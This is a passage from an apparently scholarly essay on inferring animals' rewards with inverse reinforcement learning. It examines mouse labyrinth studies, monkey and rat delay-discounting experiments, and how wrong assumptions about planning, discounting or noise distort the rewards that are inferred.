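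They used a clustering algorithm to pick out similar runs, which left 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. They also dropped roughly the first 25 runs of each mouse, when it was still learning. Two maps were enough for the thirsty mice, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at the entrance, which led to the home cage. The water map had the larger weight at first, and the home map overtook it after about six seconds. The other mice also had a home map, along with an "explore" map that gave rewards in many places and made the entrance unattractive.

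Ashwood and colleagues attribute the fall in the water weight to satiation and fatigue. But a mouse whose desire for water and for home stayed constant might behave the same way, because the port is empty for 90 seconds after the mouse drinks, so it gains nothing by staying. The model's reward depends only on the mouse's location, and its state does not include whether the port is empty. The model therefore has to represent a change in the availability of water as a change in what the mouse wants. Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method that the inferred rewards depend on the assumed planner.

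Researchers also choose the names of the goals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), which analyses the same mice, divides the thirsty animals' behaviour into a "thirsty" intention and a "tired" one, in which the mouse heads for the entrance. Researchers can therefore interpret the same walk back to the entrance as a sign that the mouse wants to be home or that it is tired. A later study adds that the mouse goes there for shelter.

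### Rewards that switch

Newer methods assume that the animal can switch between several reward functions. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) present one, called SWIRL, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. SWIRL assumes that at each moment the mouse is in a hidden mode with its own reward function, and that the chance of changing mode depends on where the mouse is. The reward can also depend on where the mouse has just been. The researchers divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, a much harder test than Ashwood and colleagues' short, similar runs. They found three modes, which they named water, home and explore.

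Their planner also uses maximum causal entropy. They set the discount factor to 0.95, which they call a standard choice, and picked the amount of noise from four values. To justify the planner, they note that the mice were taking the shortest route to the water within an hour, and from this they assume that the mice acted optimally for their internal rewards. This is good evidence that mice can find water efficiently, but weaker evidence that they plan well in the explore mode, where nobody knows what the shortest route would lead to.

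Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* that an animal can be in more than one mode at a time, as when a mouse grooms while turning. They describe behaviour as a mixture of "motifs", which are recurring combinations of situation and action, and let the proportions change smoothly. In the labyrinth, they build rewards from 127 motifs, again with a maximum-entropy planner and a discount factor they take as given. For mice moving freely in a cage, they use the motifs only to describe behaviour, not to infer rewards.

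*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network with a memory to infer which of several intentions the mouse has at each step. The network can learn how much of the past matters, whereas SWIRL's users have to decide how many earlier positions to include. The intentions the model finds in the labyrinth are again water, home and explore. It uses a discount factor of 0.97 and takes the labyrinth's layout as known.

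Sheng and colleagues' planner differs slightly from the others in that it values a position by the best action available there. The maximum-entropy planner also gives a position extra value for having several good actions to choose from. With four equally good actions, this adds $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If real mice tend to head for junctions, the way mice plan could account for part of this under the maximum-entropy planner, whereas Sheng and colleagues' planner would require mice to have a preference for junctions.

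| Study | Planner | What the researchers set | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Noisy, with a cost for steering | No discounting; state is temperature and its rate of change | Predicting held-out movements |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Maximum entropy | Discount factor tuned on held-out runs; reward depends on position | Predicting the held-out 20% of runs |
| Ke and colleagues | Maximum entropy | Discount factor 0.95; noise picked from four values; reward depends on present and previous position | Predicting the held-out 20% |
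| Wang and colleagues | Maximum entropy | Discount factor taken as given; reward built from 127 motifs | Agreement with rewards inferred earlier |
| Sheng and colleagues | Noisily rational | Discount factor 0.97; reward depends on position and action | Predicting held-out runs, in five rotations |

The latest work, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026), extends these methods to hunting and learning. Its method infers an animal's internal rewards together with the policies those rewards induce, so it too needs a planner to connect the two. Mice catching crickets switched between a few objectives during a hunt. As mice learned a labyrinth with cues, their inferred rewards changed. The fitted models predicted held-out actions and also generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance, which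 is a harder test than predicting one action at a time.

The learning result is harder to interpret. A mouse learning a cued labyrinth is finding out what the cues mean and where the corridors go. Under the definitions used here, these are beliefs, which belong to the planner. The mouse's rewards may well change too, for instance if it comes to like a cue that leads to a treat. But unless the planner in the model learns at the same pace as the mouse, some of what the mouse has found out will look like a change in what it wants.

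### Acting optimally on false beliefs

Inverse rational control tries to address this problem by dropping the assumption that the animal knows how its world works. It assumes instead that the animal acts optimally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. The researcher infers that model and the reward function together. According to Ashwood and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues (2020) did this for settings where the animal can't see everything that matters, inferring both its subjective rewards and the parameters that govern how its beliefs change. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, explains in HealthExec's *neural network simulates rational thought processes* that animals sometimes have "wrong" beliefs. His team recovered the internal model and preferences of a simulated agent from its behaviour.

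A thirsty mouse might return to a water port 30 seconds after drinking. If it knows that the port needs 90 seconds to provide water again, it can't be going there for water, so the researcher has to find something else it likes about the port. With inverse rational control, the researcher can use the simpler explanation that the mouse thinks the water comes back sooner. If $w$ is how much the mouse values a drink, $c$ is how much it dislikes the trip, and $q$ is the probability it gives to finding water, it should go when $qw > c$.

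The researcher can't tell from the trip alone how much the mouse wants water. A mouse that gives water a 20 per cent chance and values it at 10 has the same reason to go as one that gives it an 80 per cent chance and values it at 2.5. The researcher could compare this trip with trips made five minutes after a drink, when the port is certainly full. That would help to separate $q$ from $w$ if the mouse is also certain by then that the port is full, so at some point the researcher has to assume that something the animal believes is true.

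The method also needs to limit which beliefs it can attribute to the animal. An animal's beliefs can take far more numbers to describe than its behaviour does, and if they are unrestricted, almost any behaviour is optimal for almost any reward. A mouse that goes to the water port in a labyrinth may want water, but it would also go there if it hated water and believed the port was the driest place. Inverse rational control avoids this problem by describing the beliefs with a few parameters, such as how quickly the animal thinks a port refills, and assuming that the animal updates its beliefs correctly when it sees something new.

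These methods still assume that the animal makes the best possible use of what it believes, so any other failing has to appear as a false belief or an unusual reward. For example, a mouse that can't plan six junctions ahead may look like one that doubts whether there is water at the end of the maze.

### What predicting new actions tests

Researchers usually test an inferred reward by fitting the model to part of the recordings and measuring how probable it makes the animal's actions in the rest. Sheng and colleagues report an average log-likelihood of −0.65 for their method in the labyrinth and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms averaged over steps, the two methods typically assigned probabilities of about 52 and 48 per cent to the mouse's actual choice, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four actions.

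Held-out prediction is good evidence about the policy. For example, comparing Yamaguchi and colleagues' two models shows that a fed worm's movements depend on whether it is warming or cooling. Held-out prediction can also count against a combination of planner and reward. Sheng and colleagues' score falls to −0.87 with one fixed reward function, so that reward function and their planner together do not describe these mice well, but the score doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

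The held-out score also can't distinguish between compatible pairs, because they predict the same actions with the same probabilities. If we replace the reward in each of SWIRL's modes with the logarithm of the probability of each action, scaled to the amount of noise, the model describes a mouse that wants only to do what it usually does, and the score is exactly the same. Ke and colleagues' labyrinth model excludes this description by allowing rewards for places, not for actions. This restriction may be sensible, but the researchers imposed it, and the score is no evidence for it.

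Sheng and colleagues came across a milder case when they tried a variant of their method that treats switches between intentions differently. In early experiments, the variant predicted about as well but produced reward maps that were harder to interpret. They kept the version with the clearer maps. Preferring rewards that people can name is reasonable for describing behaviour, but using that preference to find out what mice want assumes that mice want things people have names for.

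The number of goals raises the same difficulty. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, the held-out score rises with every added intention, from −0.76 with two to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six, so prediction alone would give the mouse at least six goals. They settle on three because the gains are smaller after that, because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and because three allows a comparison with SWIRL. They also warn that extra intentions eventually break the behaviour into segments nobody can name.

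Researchers also test their methods on simulated animals whose rewards they know. Ashwood et al. and Ke et al. both recovered the right rewards in a small grid world, but both generated the behaviour with the same kind of planner they then used to interpret it. Such a test can expose a faulty algorithm, but it can't show that real mice plan that way.

Wang and colleagues had no known rewards for the real labyrinth, so they divided the recordings into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration with an existing method and inferred a reward for each. They call these rewards "effective ground truth" because the resulting policies closely match the mice's behaviour. The motif-based rewards reproduce the most prominent features of these inferred rewards, so the two ways of computing a reward broadly agree. Both assume noisy rationality, so they would probably share any error this assumption causes.

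### When a lapse looks like a new goal

Letting rewards switch makes it easier to mistake a change in planning for a change in wants. Suppose a mouse is on its way to water when its attention lapses. It wanders more or less at random for ten steps and then resumes its journey, wanting water throughout. SWIRL and Sheng and colleagues' method use the same planner in every mode, so they can account for those ten steps only with a new mode that has a different reward. A noisily rational animal that chooses at random must value its options about equally, so the new reward will be nearly flat.

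Suppose the noise level in the model is 0.1 and turning towards the water is worth 0.3 more than the alternative. The odds that an attentive mouse turns that way are then $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1. If a lapse raises the noise to 1, the odds fall to $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35 to 1. A model that holds the noise at 0.1 can reproduce the lower odds only by cutting the difference in value from 0.3 to 0.03. The mouse will appear to lose nine-tenths of its interest in water for ten steps and then regain it.

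The published explore modes partly resemble lapses in attention. Wang and colleagues describe a comparatively uniform reward during exploration, and in Sheng and colleagues' explore mode the mouse has no dominant target and chooses less decisively. But mice do explore, so these modes may not be lapses. Ashwood and colleagues' explore map for mice that were not water-restricted is harder to attribute to inattention, which wouldn't produce the map's clear peak near the entrance and strongly negative value at the entrance itself. Still, none of these models would detect a lapse if one occurred.

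In one case, we know the inferred reward reflects something other than a want. In SWIRL's explore mode, a mouse already at the water port gets a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ke and colleagues explain that the port gives water only every 90 seconds. They are surely right, but then the mouse leaves because there is nothing left to drink. If the port ran continuously, a mouse that was still thirsty would presumably stay, while one with SWIRL's inferred reward would keep leaving.

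Ke and colleagues also predicted behaviour better when they let the reward depend on the mouse's last three or four positions. They suggest that a mouse may not know the whole labyrinth and so relies more on where it has been. This explanation concerns the mouse's knowledge and memory, but the model represents it as a more complicated reward. When they applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena, two of the five modes strongly rewarded pausing, and these became more common over time. Earlier work had found that mice in this setting slow down and disengage. The modes describe this change well, but a mouse may pause because it wants to rest or because nothing is holding its attention.

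A researcher could also let the planner switch between modes, each with its own noise level or memory. There would then be two explanations whenever a mouse wandered, and the researcher would still have to choose between them unless something else distinguished them. Sheng and colleagues support switching goals by citing evidence that animals switch between discrete strategies. But a strategy is a policy, and an animal can change its policy by changing either what it wants or how it plans.

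### What a wrong planner costs

Researchers don't expect the assumed planner to be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked this out for the three most common planners. They suppose that a researcher has unlimited data but interprets behaviour with one planner when it came from another. They count the inferred reward as good enough if it has the same best policies as the true one or, on a stricter test, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

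Perfect optimality turned out to be the most fragile assumption. The planner that Sheng and colleagues use, which chooses noisily but values each position by its best action, is robust to at least moderate errors. Maximum causal entropy, which most of the mouse studies assume, falls in between. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions lead to outcomes.

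Assuming the wrong discount factor for a mouse in the labyrinth can do harm. Suppose a mouse at the entrance, six steps from the water port, is equally likely to set out for the water or to stay and rest, and resting is worth 1. If its true discount factor is 0.7, water six steps away keeps about 12 per cent of its value, so the water must be worth about 8.5. A researcher who assumes 0.95 will calculate that the water keeps 74 per cent of its value and is worth only 1.36. If extra bedding is worth 2 to the mouse, a keeper relying on this estimate who can put either bedding or water beside the nest will choose the bedding, although the mouse would much rather have the water.

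Ke and colleagues tried a second discount factor on the mice in the empty arena. They report that 0.7, which earlier work had found best for these recordings, gave very similar results to 0.95, and conclude that the choice made little difference. This offers limited reassurance, because their model of the arena has a separate reward for every pair of current and next behaviour, such as going from sniffing to grooming. With that much freedom, some reward reproduces the same policy whatever the discount factor is. The simplest such reward, the logarithm of how often each behaviour follows the current one, doesn't involve the discount factor. If the fitted rewards stay the same when the discount factor changes, they may be close to a restatement of the behaviour.

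The damage can also stay hidden for a long time. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers who wrote about this problem in people, imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A fully rational person would do it at once or not at all. Steinhardt and Evans inferred her preferences with a model that assumed she planned optimally apart from noise. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the model treated her whole record as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had begun. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

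Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person plans would bring it below 99 per cent, and a researcher who judged the models by their predictions would then choose the wrong reward. The data on mice in the labyrinth present a similar problem, since the mice walk at least six steps from the entrance for each drink and most of the data consists of walking. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most on the goal. For a mouse, these might be predictions of what it does when the port is dry.

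### When any compatible reward will do

Most people who develop these methods are neuroscientists or work with them, and many don't need to find the one true reward. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this case most clearly in *MA-UITD*, which infers rewards for animals that forage together and finds different ones for leaders and followers. They model each animal as noisily rational and as correctly anticipating how the others tend to behave. They accept that many rewards would fit, and say they are looking for a representative one "rather than claim recovery of the unique ground truth". The inferred reward is meant to give researchers a moment-to-moment quantity to compare with brain recordings.

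For predicting behaviour under the conditions of the experiment this defence succeeds, because any compatible pair predicts equally well. For neuroscience it is better than it first appears. Many neuroscientists look for signals of prediction error, the difference between how well things are going and how well the animal expected them to go:

$$\delta = r(s,a) + \beta V(s') - V(s)$$

Shaping with a potential $h$ adds $\beta h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward and subtracts $h$ from the value of each state. In a labyrinth, where each turn leads to one known place, these changes cancel and $\delta$ stays the same. Two researchers whose inferred rewards differ only by shaping would therefore look for the same signal in the brain, even if one thought the mouse wanted water and the other thought it enjoyed the last step before the port.

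The cancellation works only if both researchers assume the same planner and discount factor. If one thinks the mouse is short-sighted and the other thinks it dislikes walking, they will expect different signals, so brain recordings might help to decide between the two explanations. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend combining IRL with such recordings for another purpose, to find which neural activity correlates with the quantities IRL infers. The links found so far are modest. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 between inferred rewards and dopamine in mice.

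The defence doesn't cover every claim that people make with these methods. Yamaguchi and colleagues also write that they identified which states are "pleasant and unpleasant" for a worm. That claim depends on having found the right reward, and on a further inference from what a worm wants to what it feels. The defence also doesn't help someone who wants to use an inferred reward to improve an animal's surroundings. For example, a keeper who used SWIRL's explore map as a guide to what mice like would conclude that a mouse at a water port would rather be somewhere else.

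## Limited foresight and apparent impatience

In the mouse studies, researchers mostly picked the discount factor themselves, although a wrong one can badly distort the inferred reward. Psychologists have tried for decades to measure discounting directly. In the *intertemporal choice task*, an animal repeatedly chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and the experimenter calculates how quickly a reward loses value as the delay grows. Most animals look extremely impatient in this task, as if a reward lost half its value within a few seconds. They may care that little about the near future, or they may care about it but plan badly.

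### Monkeys that will not wait

In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) tested four rhesus monkeys whose access to water they had restricted. A monkey saw two coloured bars on a screen and chose one by looking at it. A bar's colour showed the size of the drink, from 75 to 212 microlitres, and its height showed the wait, up to six seconds. The shorter the wait before the drink, the longer the pause after it, so every trial took the same time whichever bar the monkey chose. A monkey that wanted to drink as much as possible would therefore have chosen the larger drink every time.

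The monkeys often took the smaller drink when it came sooner. Blanchard and Hayden summarised their choices with the usual formula for this task, called hyperbolic discounting:

$$v = \frac{V}{1 + kD}$$

Here $V$ is the size of the drink, $D$ is the delay in seconds, $v$ is what the delayed drink is worth to the monkey now, and $k$ measures how steeply the value falls. A drink loses half its value after $1/k$ seconds. Across the four monkeys, $k$ ranged from 0.380 to 0.768, so a drink lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. For monkey H, with a $k$ of 0.496, 135 microlitres in four seconds were worth only as much as 45 microlitres now, so it would have preferred 75 microlitres at once to 135 after the delay.

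A hyperbolic discounter can change its preference as time passes. If both of monkey H's drinks were ten seconds further off, the formula would give the small one a value of 12.6 and the large one 17.0, so the monkey would prefer the large one. Ten seconds later it would prefer the small one. This can't happen with exponential discounting, in which the discount factor is fixed. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014) review many experiments in *Rationalizing Decision-Making* in which people, pigeons and rats fit the hyperbolic curve better. They add that a good fit does not explain why animals discount as they do.

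### The same monkeys in a foraging task

On the same days, Blanchard and Hayden gave the monkeys a second task that imitates foraging in a patch of food that is running out. The monkey could stay and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, or leave. The first drink from a full patch was 333 microlitres, and each later one was about 22 microlitres smaller than the last. If the monkey left, it got no drink and waited 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, depending on the day, for a full patch.

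The monkey will drink the most over time if it leaves when staying would yield less per second than the best average it can achieve overall. It should leave after nine drinks if the delay is eight seconds, the pause between trials is one second, and the time it takes to choose is ignored. It then averages about 94 microlitres a second, whereas a tenth drink would yield only 84 a second. A monkey that steeply discounts future rewards should stay much longer, because the next patch is too far off to matter to it.

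All four monkeys left the patches far earlier than their own $k$ predicted. The rule for maximising intake predicted their behaviour better, even though it has no parameters to adjust. The monkeys also did not reliably stay longer in the patches on days when they seemed more impatient in the choice task. With 12 to 30 sessions per monkey, Blanchard and Hayden could have missed a weak link, but in two monkeys the correlation was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

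The monkeys' small departures from the rule are harder to interpret. Across all 9,435 patches, two monkeys left slightly too early and one slightly too late. Blanchard and Hayden then removed 271 patches as outliers. In most of these, the monkey had probably left on the first trial, perhaps by accident. With the outliers removed, three monkeys stayed slightly too long and none left too early. So whether the monkeys seem slightly too patient or too impatient depends on whether we treat 3 per cent of their decisions as slips, which is a judgement about their planner.

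Blanchard and Hayden think the foraging task measures time preference more accurately, partly because it resembles problems that monkeys evolved to solve. But a monkey that discounted the future steeply might also leave early if it enjoyed moving to a new patch. That enjoyment would have to be just strong enough to cancel the impatience at all three delays, which makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

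### Impatience or a mistake about time

If $k$ measures a genuine time preference, a drink a minute away is worth about a thirtieth as much to monkey H as the same drink now. A keeper who replaced its immediate 75 microlitres with 135 microlitres four seconds later would make it worse off by its own reward function.

The other main explanation is that the monkeys want as much to drink as possible but misjudge the pause after the drink. Suppose a monkey thinks this pause always lasts $b$ seconds. It then estimates that an option brings in $V/(D+b)$ microlitres a second, which we can rewrite as

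$$\frac{V}{D+b} = \frac{1}{b}\cdot\frac{V}{1 + D/b}$$

The factor $1/b$ is the same for both options, so the monkey makes exactly the same choices as a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1/b$. Namboodiri and colleagues point out this equivalence. No number of choices in the standard task can show whether the monkey is impatient or wrong about the pause.

On this second reading, the four monkeys acted as if the pause lasted between 1.3 and 2.6 seconds. It actually averaged about four seconds, including the second between trials. A monkey that knew this average but didn't know that longer waits led to shorter pauses would have a $k$ of 0.25. The measured values can be explained only if the monkeys also underestimated the pause. The keeper who gave monkey H the larger drink would then be benefiting it by 60 microlitres a trial.

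Experiments that change the pause can separate the two readings, since the pause should not matter to a monkey that simply discounts its next drink. Namboodiri and colleagues describe three experiments that Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden ran in 2013. In the first, the researchers shuffled the pauses between the two options, and the monkeys chose as before, so the monkeys had not learned which pause went with which option. In the second, they marked the end of the pause with a small extra drink, the same for both options, and the monkeys chose the larger reward more often. In the third, they gave both options the same pause and varied it from 0 to 10 seconds. The monkeys' measured impatience changed with the pause, but as if each pause were shorter than it was. Pearson and colleagues had earlier made monkeys more patient by showing the pause on the screen.

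These results suggest that much of $k$ comes from the planner. *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, a review of this research, goes further and finds very little evidence that animals choose the sooner reward because they are impulsive. It suggests they may discount only weakly, or not at all, and fail to account for the full pause.

Another experiment from the same laboratory is hard to reconcile with steep discounting of any kind. Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014), in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, gave three monkeys a series of up to five drinks half a second apart, then let them choose between repeating it and taking a standard series. When only one of the five places held a drink, the monkeys valued the series more if the drink came last. With a $k$ of 0.5, a two-second delay should have halved a drink's value. To fit these choices, $k$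 would have to be negative, although the monkeys had positive values in the standard task. They also preferred drinks of 2, 2, 2 and 8 units to the same drinks followed by a further drink of 1 unit. Perhaps they wanted the series to end well, which would be a fact about their reward function, or perhaps they remembered its end best and judged the whole by it, which would be a fact about their planner.

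### Why monkeys might misjudge the pause

Namboodiri and colleagues doubt that misjudged time fully explains animals' apparent impatience. In many timing tasks, animals measure intervals from milliseconds to minutes too accurately to make the errors that this explanation requires. Earlier experiments had also found a less clear link between the pause and measured impatience.

They propose instead that animals use the past to judge what their time is worth. An animal can't know which rewards it will meet later, so it looks back over some period $T$ and works out its average rate of reward, $a$. It then picks the option that would give the highest rate over the past period and the coming wait together. A reward $r$ after a delay $t$ is therefore worth

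$$v = \frac{r - at}{1 + t/T}$$

The term $at$ is what the animal would normally expect to earn during the wait. If it has earned nothing so far, $a$ is zero, and the expression becomes the hyperbolic formula with $k = 1/T$. An animal that looks back one second prefers 100 microlitres after one second to 150 after three, but one that looks back six seconds prefers the 150. On this account, a monkey that chooses the small drink wants as much as it can get over the whole session, and seems impatient because its look-back period is short. Monkey H would again benefit from the keeper's larger drink.

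The objection about accurate timing may be less damaging than it looks. The shuffling experiment showed that the monkeys did not connect each pause with the right option, and they could fail at this even with an excellent sense of time. A monkey may also time well only when doing so earns it more reward. Mikhael, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, assume that attention takes effort, so an animal should attend closely only where better information earns enough extra reward. In their model, the animal's estimate is a weighted average of what it has measured and what it expects in that setting, with more weight on the measurement when it has attended closely. A timing task rewards close attention, but nothing the monkey does during the pause in the choice task changes what it gets, so under the model it should attend less and underestimate the pause.

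This makes it harder to say what the monkey wants. It wants to drink, but it may also want to avoid the effort of attending to the pause. If so, that effort belongs in its reward function, and ignoring the pause may be the best thing it can do. If instead its brain can't attend to everything at once, the limit belongs to its planner. In either case, a keeper who chose the larger drink for the monkey would spare it the effort. But a keeper who trained it to track the pause would be imposing effort that the monkey may have been sensible to avoid.

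### Rats that noticed the pause

Rats seem to have a real preference for earlier rewards. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019), eight rats could press a lever for sugar water that gradually ran out, or poke their noses into a hole at the back of the box to move on. The rats stayed longer than would have maximised their intake. In one experiment, each lever press took 15 seconds in total, and the reward came either at once or after three seconds. The rats left about two presses earlier when the reward was delayed, although their rate of reward was the same. This fits a dislike of delayed rewards, but an animal that overlooks the time after a reward would behave the same way.

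To check for that, Kane and colleagues gave another eight rats a pause of 3 or 12 seconds after each reward. The rats left earlier when the pause was longer, as they should if they noticed it. The same rats then did two versions of an intertemporal choice task. A longer wait slowed down the whole session in the first version but not in the second, which was like the monkeys' task in this respect. Each extra second of waiting put the rats off about a third less in the second version, so they understood something about the pauses, but they still disliked waiting.

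The model that best fitted both tasks mixes a steep exponential curve with a shallow one. Kane and colleagues fitted it to each rat's behaviour in each task and tested how well it predicted that rat's behaviour in the other task. For three of the eight rats, the curve from foraging predicted the choice task better than the curve from the choice task did. The reverse was not true of any rat. They conclude that the rats' behaviour in both tasks reflects time preferences, not a failure to understand the tasks. They allow that some other distortion in how rats perceive time could explain their reaction to the pause.

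Even if the curve is right, part of it may come from poor foresight. Kane and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an animal trying to maximize its long-run reward will look like a hyperbolic discounter if it is less certain about the timing of more distant events. They also found that the same choices implied much less discounting when they modelled the rats as considering all future rewards instead of only the next one.

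### Recovering the discount factor and the reward together

Running more trials would not solve this problem, because in general a discount factor and a reward function can't be recovered together from behaviour. For any discount factor between 0 and 1, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward function that fits the behaviour of a noisily rational animal. A complete record of what an animal does in one environment is therefore compatible with extreme patience, extreme impatience and anything between them.

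Blanchard and Hayden could calculate $k$ only because they assumed that the monkeys valued an immediate drink in proportion to its size and did not find waiting unpleasant in itself. Under these assumptions about what the monkeys wanted, monkey H should be indifferent between 75 microlitres now and 135 in about 1.6 seconds. If the value of a drink instead grows only with the square root of its size, 135 microlitres are worth about a third more than 75 rather than four-fifths more, and the same indifference implies a $k$ of 0.21, less than half the published figure.

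Economists face the same problem with people. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2020) first fix the reward of one action in every state, usually at zero. They also need an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some choice has the same immediate reward in two situations but leads to different futures. If people choose differently in the two situations, the difference must come from how they weigh the future. Each restriction gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor.

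The equation can have more than one solution. Suppose the only difference between two situations is that one leads to an extra reward of 1 after one step and a loss of 1 after two. With a discount factor of $\beta$, the difference is worth $\beta - \beta^2$ now. If the animal's choices show that this value is 0.24, its discount factor could be 0.4 or 0.6. A second restriction might exclude one of these.

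The monkeys' foraging task seems to provide such a restriction, because leaving brings no drink whether the delay is 4.8 or 12.8 seconds. A researcher could assume that leaving is equally rewarding both times and attribute any difference in behaviour to how the monkeys weigh the future. But if monkeys dislike sitting in front of a screen with nothing to drink, the longer delay is worse in itself, and the researcher will mistake this dislike for impatience. The monkeys' choices alone can't show whether the restriction holds.

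*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao et al., 2024) considers several agents that share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Sharing rewards could help because it reduces the number of unknowns. In the earlier example with 10 states and 2 actions in each, three animals' policies provide 30 numbers, and if the animals share rewards, there are only 23 unknowns (20 rewards and 3 discount factors). The rewards and discount factors may still not be uniquely determined. For example, if the task never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the animals' behaviour.

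Real animals may not share a reward function, as this approach assumes. One of Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys had a $k$ twice as large as another's. If both valued drinks and waiting in the same way, a method like this could use the difference to learn about their foresight. But if one simply disliked waiting more, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to foresight.

### Vervet monkeys in the wild

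Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to estimate both unknowns from the behaviour of wild vervet monkeys. In a field experiment by other researchers, the monkeys visited food platforms, either alone or against a competitor. Zheng assumed that a monkey's reward depended on the kind of food it got and how far it had to travel, and estimated the weight of each together with the discount factor. The estimates suggested that, when alone, the monkeys were farsighted and cared only about the food they preferred. In competition, they valued immediate rewards in much the same way, but how much they discounted the future depended on their social status.

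Zheng concludes that the weights and the discount factor can be recovered jointly. This is consistent with the general result, because a reward built from two features allows far fewer alternatives than one with a separate number for every state and action. The estimate of the discount factor depends on restricting the reward to those two features. If a monkey also cared about something else, such as staying away from a rival, the method could account for it only by changing the weights or the discount factor. Zheng also found that the function that measures the fit is not guaranteed to have a single peak, so a search for the best discount factor can stop at a value that is better only than its neighbours.

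The effect of social status may have another explanation. A monkey that expects a rival to take the food has good reason to give later food less weight, however patient it is. Zheng allowed for this by including the competitor's likely moves in the model's transitions. But if a monkey overestimates how often its rival will reach the food first, the model can represent that error as a lower discount factor. An observer might then think that a monkey cares less about the future after losing rank, when it has only become more pessimistic about reaching the food first.

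### When the discounting is known

Even if a researcher knew exactly how an animal discounts, the reward would still be ambiguous. If the discounting is not exponential, the researcher would also need to know how the animal deals with its own changes of mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates such a change of mind with someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefit a step after that. The person divides immediate rewards by 1, rewards one step away by 2, and rewards two steps away by 3. At the start, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so joining and exercising looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so going home looks better.

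The outcome depends on the type of planner. A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees the change of mind and never joins. All three have the same reward function and discount in the same way. Someone who saw only that the sophisticated person did not join might conclude that they had no interest in exercise.

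Skalse and Abate studied noisy versions of all three planners, in tasks that always end after a limited number of steps. For the naïve and sophisticated planners, they proved that behaviour determines the reward only up to a form of potential shaping, which moves reward between states without changing what the animal does. Their results cover any discount function, including that of an animal that looks only three steps ahead, giving full weight to those steps and none to anything later.

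This ambiguity matters when someone tries to correct for an animal's impatience. Skalse and Abate show that in nearly all such tasks, two reward functions can produce the same behaviour under one form of discounting and different behaviour under another. This holds whenever the two forms give different weight to a reward one step away, compared with one now.

Suppose a monkey gives half weight to a reward one step away and can have 75 microlitres now or 135 after one step. If it cares only about drinks, the larger one is worth 67.5 to it, so it usually takes the smaller. It would behave the same way if it got 67.5 from starting to wait and nothing from the larger drink. A keeper who knows exactly how the monkey discounts might ask what it would choose if it gave the future full weight. It would wait for the 135 microlitres under the first reward function, but take the small drink under the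 second, because waiting would still be worth only 67.5.

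## Noise, persistence and rules of thumb

An animal often chooses differently when it faces the same choice twice. Most methods for inferring rewards treat this as noise, so every conclusion about how much the animal wants something depends on how noisy its choices are. The apparent noise may also be curiosity, a change of strategy or a change of appetite. Behaviour is similarly hard to interpret when an animal persists with something for longer than it seems worth, or prefers one of two equally good foods.

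### How strongly an animal prefers something

Suppose a jay chooses a mealworm over bread on 73 per cent of occasions. With the amount of noise written out as $\sigma$, noisy rationality gives the probability of choosing the worm as

$$\pi(\text{worm}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\,(Q_{w} - Q_{b})/\sigma\right)}$$

Here $Q_w$ and $Q_b$ are the values of the worm and the bread to the jay, and $\sigma$ is called the temperature. When the temperature is close to zero, the jay almost always takes the better food, and when it is very large, the jay chooses almost at random. Odds of 73 to 27 have a logarithm of about 1, so the gap in value divided by the temperature is about 1. The gap could be 1 with a temperature of 1, or 10 with a temperature of 10, and watching the jay make the same choice another thousand times would not show which is right.

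A second jay chooses the worm 95 per cent of the time, which makes its ratio about 3. If the two jays are equally careful, the second wants the worm more, and a keeper with one worm left should give it to that bird. But if the first jay has a temperature of 10 and the second a temperature of 1, the gaps are 10 and 3, and the first bird should get the worm. To rank the two birds, the keeper has to assume something about their noise, and their choices don't support any such assumption.

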